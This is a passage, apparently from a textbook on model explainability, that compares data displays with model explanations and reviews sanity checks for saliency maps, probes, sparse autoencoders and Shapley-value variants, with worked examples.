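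Both panels also let users change a value and see the result. In the counterfactual panel, raising a programmer's repositories from 3 to 6 reruns the deployed model and shows its new prediction. In the causal panel, the same change gives an estimate of what would happen to the real outcome. The two numbers may differ without either being wrong. An editable input therefore does not by itself make a panel a model explanation, because the software may be running a model other than the deployed one.

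The dashboard can filter its charts to a *cohort*, such as programmers with more than five years of experience. A chart of their employers is still a data display, because the filter does not use the deployed model. If the user selects programmers with high model scores, the chart becomes an output display, since a different model would have produced a different selection.

Google's What-If Tool combines both kinds of interaction. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes it as supporting data slicing (a form of filtering) and counterfactual analysis. Slicing only changes which records the user sees. In counterfactual analysis, she edits one record and reruns the model, and learns something about the model that may not have been in any of the records, as the officer did when she shortened Cedar's silence.

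### Fitting a model to explain the data

Business software often fits a model for the same purpose as the causal panel, though usually without trying to separate cause from correlation. The key influencers chart in Power BI takes an outcome column, fits a regression to the records and ranks other columns by their relation to the outcome. Tableau's Explain Data starts from one value in a chart, estimates its expected value with a statistical model, and suggests other fields that may account for the difference. A shop manager who uses these tools to find out why sales fell in March wants an explanation of the sales data. She will never deploy the fitted model and uses it only as evidence about her customers.

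The choice of outcome column can change what a key influencers chart explains without changing its layout. Suppose a bank has one column recording who defaulted and another containing its own model's risk scores. If an analyst sets defaults as the outcome, the chart describes borrowers. If she chooses the risk scores, the chart's regression becomes a surrogate for the bank's model, and the chart describes that model as far as a regression can imitate it.

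Schuler (2025), in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*, presents SAInT, a research tool that also uses models to study data. It trains several models on a dataset, selects the one with the lowest error, and measures how sensitive that model's predictions are to each input. It also explains single predictions with SHAP or with LIME, which fits a simple model around one record. Schuler argues that because the software automates the training and selection, users can make statements about "the properties of datasets, rather than models".

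For the whole dataset, SAInT calculates *Sobol indices*. The first-order index of an input *X*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the variance in the output *Y* that this input produces alone:

*S*<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[*Y* | *X*<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(*Y*)

A second index, the total index, also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. *Y* is the model's output as the software varies the inputs across their ranges, so the calculation amounts to editing the inputs and rerunning the model many times. For Model A, the hours of silence would have an index of 1 and every other input would have an index of 0.

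Schuler's demonstration gives reason to doubt that these indices describe the dataset. She trained models on records of 891 *Titanic* passengers to predict who survived. For a 19-year-old man in third class and a 17-year-old girl in first class, LIME ranked passenger class and sex as the most influential inputs. In the global analysis, the leading inputs were class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard, and sex had less effect. In the records, about three-quarters of the women survived but only about a fifth of the men. Anyone who read the global chart as a description of the passengers would seriously underestimate how closely survival was related to sex.

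The way SAInT codes the data may have contributed. The software turns sex into two columns, one for female and one for male. If the analysis varies the columns separately, it splits the effect of sex between them and tests imaginary passengers who are both female and male, or neither.

When Schuler removed the two least influential inputs and trained a new model, the sensitivity indices of the remaining inputs changed, even though the passengers' recorded ages and cabin classes had not. The indices described whichever model SAInT was analysing. Anyone using them to describe the passengers needs grounds for thinking that the model comes close to the best possible predictor, as Laura did with her students' grades.

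### Views built on explanation methods

Some research systems visualise the output of explanation methods. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' XALIGN shows the results of several methods for the same random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It places heat maps for LIME, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP side by side. The last two are both versions of SHAP, but TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees, whereas KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values by sampling. Each row of a heat map is a feature, each column is a range of its values, and the colour shows whether values in that range push the prediction towards or away from a chosen class. Squares on top show how many of the forest's if-then rules for the class involve that range.

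A heat map of this kind can be no more faithful than the method that produces its attribution scores, because those scores are the only information the drawing software receives about the forest. If LIME gave two different forests the same scores, their heat maps would be identical, and zooming or sorting could not reveal the difference. If a score has the wrong sign, the map shows the wrong colour.

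The view can also lose information that the method had. XALIGN averages the scores of all the records in a range, so strong effects in opposite directions can cancel out. The squares come from rules extracted directly from the trees, but their size depends on the number of rules, regardless of how many records each rule affects. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that a large square does not imply a large effect. In a weather example, minimum cloud height appeared in many rules, but its heat map was mostly pale.

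A display of several methods can still reveal problems that a single method would hide. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues trained a forest of 200 trees on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants, and it classified 75.67% of 300 test cases correctly. TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME all associated long loans and large amounts with bad credit risk, and the rules generally supported this. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME showed that several middle and higher ranges lowered the predicted risk, while KernelSHAP showed little effect outside the youngest group. For "other installment plans", the three methods agreed, but the rules contradicted them. A bank that saw only one heat map would not know that these results depended on the method.

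Disagreement between the methods does not show which one is wrong, and they may be measuring somewhat different things because they make different assumptions. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values and so are not fully independent. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues add that agreement does not make the model correct, fair or causally valid.

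In the weather example, the data describe another model, the weather prediction model ICON. The researchers compared the ice in ICON's clouds with observations and sorted 2,148 events by whether ice appeared in both, only in ICON or only in the observations. They then trained a random forest to predict the category. XALIGN explains the forest, which relied on features such as cloud cover and temperature. A meteorologist can use the result as a clue to where ICON goes wrong, much as a developer uses Microsoft's error tree. The meteorologist would have to examine ICON itself to learn why it puts ice in a particular cloud.

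Three specialists tried XALIGN on the weather data, and all agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions. One agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure.

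## Tests that change the model and keep the data

The heat maps in XALIGN would look informative even if the methods behind them had captured nothing about the forest. To check a method, researchers can keep the data, replace the trained model with one that has learned nothing, and compute the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it depends little on what the trained model learned.

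The replacement model is usually a network with the same architecture and random weights. A second trained model would make a weaker test, because two models trained on the same records may have learned the same rule, and a good method should then explain them similarly. A random network shares only its inputs and architecture with the original, so any part of the explanation that stays the same after the replacement must come from one of those two.

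### Image maps that ignored the network

In the late 2010s, much of the work on explaining image classifiers produced *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel by its supposed importance to the prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that visual appeal had often guided the design of these methods. They ran two randomisation tests on several of these methods, using networks that included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

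In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input, and redrew the maps at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | When the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes with a small change in the pixel | The map changes |
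| Grad-CAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map of regions | The map changes |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | The outline stays, the signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two | The outline stays, the signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | The map stays |
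| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | The map stays |

The outline remains visible in gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps of a random network because both methods multiply by the pixel values. For example, four pixels of a white digit on a black background might have values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.2, the products are 0, 0, 0.36 and −0.16. A random network with gradients −0.6, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 gives 0, 0, −0.27 and 0.40. The nonzero scores have opposite signs in the two networks, but a map that shows only the size of each score is dark for the first two pixels and bright for the last two in both cases.

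The measurements followed the same pattern. The rank correlation between the original and the new maps, which measures how similarly they rank the pixels, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the pixels' values, the maps remained similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomized.

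For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They trained networks until their outputs matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which a network can achieve only by memorising them. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. The test therefore removes the relation between images and labels but still uses a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised, it can't have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

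The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in this test too, as did the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages an explanation over noisy copies of the image. The Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant. Someone who saw only that map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. The two looked very similar. To explain why, they analyzed a network with a single layer of small filters. In an even patch of sky, the same filters are active at every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, the set of active filters changes and the gradient changes with it, so the wing stands out even if the filters are random.

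They concluded that methods which fail the test are unsuitable for debugging a model, or for any other task that depends on what the model learned. A map from such a method might still contain some information about the architecture.

### How a random network redraws its input

Earlier the same year, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had worked out why Guided Backpropagation produces clean pictures. They gave VGG-16, a trained image classifier, a photograph of a tabby cat and drew maps for several classes, most of them picked at random. The plain gradient maps were noisy and differed greatly between classes. The Guided Backpropagation maps were clean and hardly changed, although the evidence for "tabby" should be in different pixels from the evidence for an unrelated class.

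Their proof concerns a small network with random weights. Each of its filters multiplies a patch of the image by the filter's own weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on only if it is positive. To draw a map, a method goes back through the network and adds up the filters that were active on each patch. If the patch is *y*, the filters are *w*<sub>i</sub>, and *V*<sub>i</sub> is the weight with which filter *i* counts towards the class, the patch contributes

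Σ *h*(*V*<sub>i</sub>) *w*<sub>i</sub>, summed over the filters with *w*<sub>i</sub> · *y* > 0

For the plain gradient, *h* leaves *V*<sub>i</sub> as it is. For Guided Backpropagation, *h* sets negative values to zero.

The random filters point in all directions, but only those that point roughly towards the patch are active. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, −0.7), (1.0, 0.2) and (−0.9, 0.4). The first three are active, and their average is (0.8, 0), a dimmer copy of the patch. The second components cancel exactly in this invented example, and they nearly cancel when there are many random filters. Guided Backpropagation adds only the active filters with positive weights, so it restores the patches across the whole image. With the plain gradient, about half of the weights *V*<sub>i</sub> are negative, so the copies of the patch also cancel and leave random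 noise.

By the theorem, the Guided Backpropagation map *s*(*x*) is approximately the input *x*, whatever the class, if the network has enough filters. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that only on the order of a thousand are needed to bring the error below 0.1. An older method, DeconvNet, produces noise in the simplest network but behaves much like Guided Backpropagation if the network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window.

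The theorem does not apply directly to a trained network, because the weights are not independent random draws. Nie and colleagues analyze trained networks separately and rely on experiments such as the one with the cat. They claim that, in general, the method at least partly recovers the image. At least in a random network, then, a Guided Backpropagation map displays the input data, even though it is computed through a model.

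### A dispute over the choice of images

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. A photograph of a single bird is a poor test case because a good method and an edge detector would both highlight the bird. The paper instead uses images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determines the label. A faithful map should highlight the digit if the network learned to name digits and the shape if it learned to name shapes.

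Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, with maps that highlighted the correct object and looked different from those of a random network. The paper finds no reason in these tests to prefer either method, which contradicts the ranking from 2018. The result is still compatible with the theorem, because the networks that had to pick out one object had trained weights. A method could find the right object by redrawing only the part of a picture that a trained network responds to, without showing which details of the object mattered.

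The paper also points out that nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph. Its two-object images provide a partial ground truth, because the task's designer decides which object matters.

### Probes and control tasks

At each layer, a language model represents a word as a different list of numbers. To find out what information a representation holds, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the word, such as its part of speech, from these numbers. High accuracy may not mean that the model represents the property, because the probe could have learned the task from its own training data. If it can identify the word "harbour" from the numbers, it can learn from its training examples that "harbour" is usually a noun.

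Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate the two possibilities. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech, using data with 45 part-of-speech tags. They then gave each word in the vocabulary one of these tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word occurred, so if "harbour" was tagged as an adverb, it was an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe gets them right only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang call predicting the random tags a *control task*. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task.

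| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it also memorises arbitrary tags far better, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. The usual precaution is dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably help. Reducing the probe to ten hidden units did help, with almost no loss of accuracy.

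Hewitt and Liang also used a baseline network that combined ELMo's basic word vectors across the sentence with random, untrained weights. On the real tags, a linear probe reached 96.3% with this network and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer, so training appeared to add almost nothing to accuracy. On the random tags, the probe scored 75.7% with the untrained network and 65.2% with the second layer. Individual words were harder for the probe to identify from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe's accuracy on the real tags with that layer came more from something ELMo had learned about sentences.

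*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks. The probe it tests, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested that it was the most selective. The paper resolves this conflict by questioning whether the score on random tags depends only on the probe. A probe can look up the tag for "harbour" only if the representation reveals that the word is "harbour", so a low score may mean either that the probe is weak at memorising or that the words are hard to identify. Hewitt and Liang's own account of ELMo's two layers relies on the second possibility.

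Researchers still use control tasks. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to models that write out their reasoning step by step. Its probes take the model's internal state at some step and predict whether transplanting that state into another run will succeed. States from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state is. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, so position alone can't explain their scores. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

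### Feature dashboards and an illusion in BERT

A researcher who trains a probe has already decided which property to look for. With a *feature dashboard*, she starts from a part of the model, such as a single neuron, and looks at the texts that activate it most. If the texts have something in common, she may conclude that the neuron detects it.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested the same model, Google's language model BERT, on different collections of text. The apparent role of neuron 221 in the last layer changed with the collection. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences reported historical events and began with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

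To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was random or top-ranked. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 top-ranked sets for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they varied with the collection, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 resulting sets of sentences, about the same rate as for neurons. A coherent list of examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a special role in the model, since arbitrary combinations of units produce such lists about as often.

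Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but which sentences they are depends on the collection. A few directions did have a meaning that held across collections. In each collection, 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs they examined showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. Only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages they had used to test neuron 221. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

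*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that each promote one particular next word, and argues that they should behave more consistently than the neurons in BERT and so avoid the illusion. Its examples come from the Pile, a large text dataset that combines many smaller ones. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind of text.

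### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Single neurons may also be the wrong units. Many researchers suspect that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts the model's activations at some layer, *x*, into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, from which it rebuilds the original:

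*x* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>*d*<sub>m</sub>

Each direction *d*<sub>j</sub> is a *feature*, and *z*<sub>j</sub> measures how active it is. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding *x* accurately with few active features. Because an SAE may have tens of thousands of features, a language model usually writes a short description of each one from the examples that activate it most. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active. If the predictions are good, the feature counts as interpretable.

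Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the saliency tests to this procedure. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on four versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with new random weights throughout
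- a model with new random weights but the original word vectors

A fifth version, the control, was the trained model, but it received fresh random numbers every time a word occurred, so no word had a stable identity. Each SAE saw 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and kept 32 features active at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the descriptions.

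In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random curves overlapped for the largest model, but for the smallest, the random versions did noticeably worse. The results held for Pythia-160M when Heap and colleagues varied the size of the SAE, and repeating part of the experiment with a billion tokens gave similar results.

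One feature from the untrained version of the largest model was most active on the word "trainers", in passages about a tennis club, simulation software and running shoes. Its dashboard page would look coherent even though the network had learned nothing, because an untrained network still gives each word its own stable set of numbers, which an SAE can learn to recognise. Another feature, from a model with random weights, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic description called it a feature for people or entities with authority over something, a much more abstract concept than the spelling the examples shared.

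Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. Some features of the trained model were active on many words and easy to describe, and the random models had no comparable group. This difference doesn't show up in an average score because a feature for a single word is also easy to describe.

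They therefore do not claim that SAEs fail on trained models. They also allow that an SAE may describe a random network correctly, since such a network preserves some of the structure of its input and the SAE could be detecting that structure. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title criticizes the metrics.

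Two earlier studies did find a difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that interpretability scores separated the two in models with a single layer, and in 2024 Karvonen and colleagues got much more meaningful features from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that in their own results the gap between trained and random models was also wider in small models, and that chess differs from language. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, so an SAE that picks out rare patterns will find meaningful ones even in raw text, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and one collection of text.

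A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), left the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. The experiments mainly used Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the directions *d*<sub>j</sub> stayed at random values. In another, the part of the SAE that decides when a feature is active stayed largely random. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

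The partly random versions scored almost as well as normal SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to identify a concept such as a text's topic. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a real concept could end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The versions with fully random parts were much worse at rebuilding the activations. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance, against 85% for a normal SAE of the same type.

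The results are more damaging on the test of identifying a concept with one feature, where an SAE with completely random directions and a normal one both scored 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

They also trained SAEs on artificial activations so that they could check the results against known features. They mixed 3,200 invented features into only 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed the rest. Like Heap and colleagues, the researchers describe their findings as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs themselves.

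### Features as a tool for reading texts

The feature for "trainers" reveals nothing about what its network learned, but it would still help someone who wanted to find passages about trainers. Several groups now use SAEs in this way, with a collection of texts as the thing they want to explain. In HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, the texts come with an outcome, such as news headlines with the number of readers who clicked on them. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, describes three steps:

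1. Software turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and trains an SAE on the embeddings.
2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model compares texts in which a selected feature is strongly active with texts in which it is not, and describes the difference as a hypothesis, such as "headlines that pose a question get more clicks".

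The port authority could apply this to 1,000 inspection reports, some of which led to the detention of a ship. If the method suggests that reports mentioning a repainted name more often end in detention, the staff can mark the reports by hand and count. If 30 of the 100 reports that mention repainting led to detention, against 45 of the other 900, the rates are 30% and 5%. The count uses neither the SAE nor the embedding model, so replacing them would not change it. *Position* likewise notes that researchers who have identified a concept can annotate the data for it directly. It contrasts this with work on a language model's behaviour, where researchers look for the concepts that are active while the model completes a task.

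The count still doesn't show that repainting itself matters, because older ships may be repainted more often and inspectors may detain them more readily. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step to deal with such cases. The researcher names other variables, such as the ship's age, and the statistical model selects features that help predict the outcome after accounting for those variables.

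The SAE can learn its features from texts other than those under study. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes SAE features for social science, uses an SAE already trained on an outside collection. That saves work, but a concept found only in the new texts may have no feature of its own. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives one common type of SAE as a simplified topic model, a statistical method for finding recurring themes in a set of documents. Social scientists and historians have long used topic models to study documents, with no neural network to explain.

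It is harder to tell what is being explained when the texts come from AI models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of several chatbots and finds, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5. This finding describes the models' outputs but does not explain why they differ. *Position* also reports a study of the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots, in which raters often preferred toxic responses. This finding describes the raters' choices, but it could also help to explain the behaviour of a chatbot trained on those ratings.

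### What a pass leaves open

A selective probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Suppose the port authority's risk network computes each ship's flag in a middle layer, and the next layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe could recover the flag with high accuracy and high selectivity, yet changing the flag in that layer would not change any score. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes.

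Even a successful change of this kind may not identify the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues ran such a test, replacing some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still answers that its people speak French. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. Both sets of features let the researchers steer the model, but at most one could be the set of concepts the model itself uses to represent information.

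Saliency maps can be over-read in a similar way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier that produces its own maps. The researchers randomised its layers, found that the maps changed a great deal, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". They may be right, but the test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights. Researchers could check the regions themselves by covering them up and seeing whether the classification changes.

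A panel can depend on the model and still be wrong every time. If the harbour display named "flag" as the decisive input whenever Model A was running and "hours silent" whenever Model B was, it would pass any test that checks only whether the display changes with the model, even though Model A actually uses hours silent and Model B uses flag. Widely used methods can make a milder version of this mistake. For example, some ways of computing Shapley values give credit to an input that the model does not use at all.

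## Shapley values that describe the model or the data

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Every group of members has a definite payoff, but most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so researchers have to decide what the output would be without them. One of the two usual ways of doing this can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use, even when the calculation is correct.

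Let *v*(*S*) be the payoff of a group *S*. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff when he joins. Because this amount depends on who is already there, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For player *i* among *n* players:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)], summed over all groups *S* without *i*

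The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. With two players there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists four conditions that only this formula meets. The values add up to the full group's payoff minus the empty group's. Players who always add the same amount get the same credit, and a player who never adds anything gets none. If one game is a weighted sum of others, its values are the same weighted sum of their values. All four conditions apply to a given *v* and don't specify how to obtain it from a model.

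### Two ways to leave out a feature

For a model *f* and a case *x*, researchers usually define *v*(*S*) as the output to expect when only the features in *S* are known. Let *x*<sub>S</sub> be the known values and *X*<sub>R</sub> the remaining features, which vary as they do in the data. The *interventional* version is

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*<sub>S</sub>, *X*<sub>R</sub>)]

and the *observational* version is

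*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*<sub>S</sub>, *X*<sub>R</sub>) | *X*<sub>S</sub> = *x*<sub>S</sub>]

If a ship's only known feature is its length, 300 metres, the interventional version combines that length with the tonnages of all ships, including fishing boats. The observational version uses only the tonnages of ships that are 300 metres long. The interventional version is also called "marginal", and the observational version "conditional". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

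Suppose a model computes *f*(*x*) = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> and ignores a second input, *x*<sub>2</sub>. The inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is *x* = (1, 1), for which the output is 2, compared with an average of 0. Given *x*<sub>2</sub>, the expected value of *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8*x*<sub>2</sub>, so someone who knows only that *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 should expect *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 0.8 and the output to be 1.6.

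| Known features | Interventional *v* | Observational *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only | 2 | 2 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> only | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In each line below, the first term is for the order in which the feature comes first, and the second is for the order in which it comes last.

Interventional: φ<sub>1</sub> = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2

Interventional: φ<sub>2</sub> = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0

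Observational: φ<sub>1</sub> = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2

Observational: φ<sub>2</sub> = ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8

Both pairs add up to 2. The interventional pair, (2, 0), measures how much the output changes when you set one input to its value and leave the others alone. The observational pair, (1.2, 0.8), measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output. If the correlation were 0.5, the observational values would be 1.5 and 0.5, even though the model would be the same. The interventional values would not change, but they also depend somewhat on the data. If the mean of *x*<sub>1</sub> rose to 0.5, the first value would fall from 2 to 1.

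The five ships on the harbour map show what each version can reveal about a model. Model A marks ships with long silences and Model B marks ships from two states, and they agree on all five ships. If these ships are the whole dataset, the average output is 0.6. Cedar is marked red, which is an output of 1, so there is 0.4 to divide between its flag and its silence. Cedar is the only ship from Sudmark and the only one that was silent for 11 hours. Either fact identifies it and raises the expected output to 1, so the observational values are 0.2 each under both models. The interventional values give all 0.4 to silence under Model A and all 0.4 to the flag under Model B. They differ between the models because they combine Cedar's flag with other ships' silences, much as the officer did when she changed Cedar's record. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the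 data manifold*, show that observational values are the same for any two models that agree on the data.

### Mortality, loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values should depend on the purpose. They call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and compare them on three real datasets using linear models.

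For the first dataset, Chen and colleagues used health survey records of 25,535 people to train a model that predicted who would die within five years. Its inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional values gave BMI no importance. The observational values depended on which features the researchers included in the explanation. When they included only the model's four inputs, the observational values were close to the interventional ones. When they added BMI, it received credit because it is correlated with the inputs, and the other features became relatively less important.

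Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could show when a model still depends indirectly, through other inputs, on a sensitive feature that a company has removed. They add that a simple analysis of correlations could find those inputs too. An auditor who saw only the credit for BMI couldn't tell whether the model used BMI itself or something correlated with it.

For the second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another in that order, and measured how much the predicted log odds of default changed. Log odds are a rescaled form of probability, which a logistic regression computes as a weighted sum of the features. The predicted risk fell much further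 when they followed the interventional ranking.

The algebra nearly guarantees this result. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is β<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>), its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Setting the feature to its mean lowers the output by that amount, so no other ranking can do better. In the worked example, setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0 does nothing, although the observational value of *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0.8. An applicant who followed the observational ranking might therefore waste effort on features that the bank's model ignores. The experiment does not test whether the changes would help anyone repay a loan, and applicants cannot change some features, such as age.

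In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes were causal. They trained a Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the total absolute size of its coefficients and tends to keep only a few of any group of correlated inputs. They then ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The observational ranking recovered more causal genes at each position in the list than the interventional one, and both did better than a random order.

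If the Lasso drops a causal gene because a correlated one can replace it, the dropped gene has an interventional value of zero but still receives some credit under the observational values. However, a gene with no effect on the response would also receive credit if it were correlated with a causal one. The observational values therefore gave a better list of candidates for further testing, but they can't by themselves show which genes are causal.

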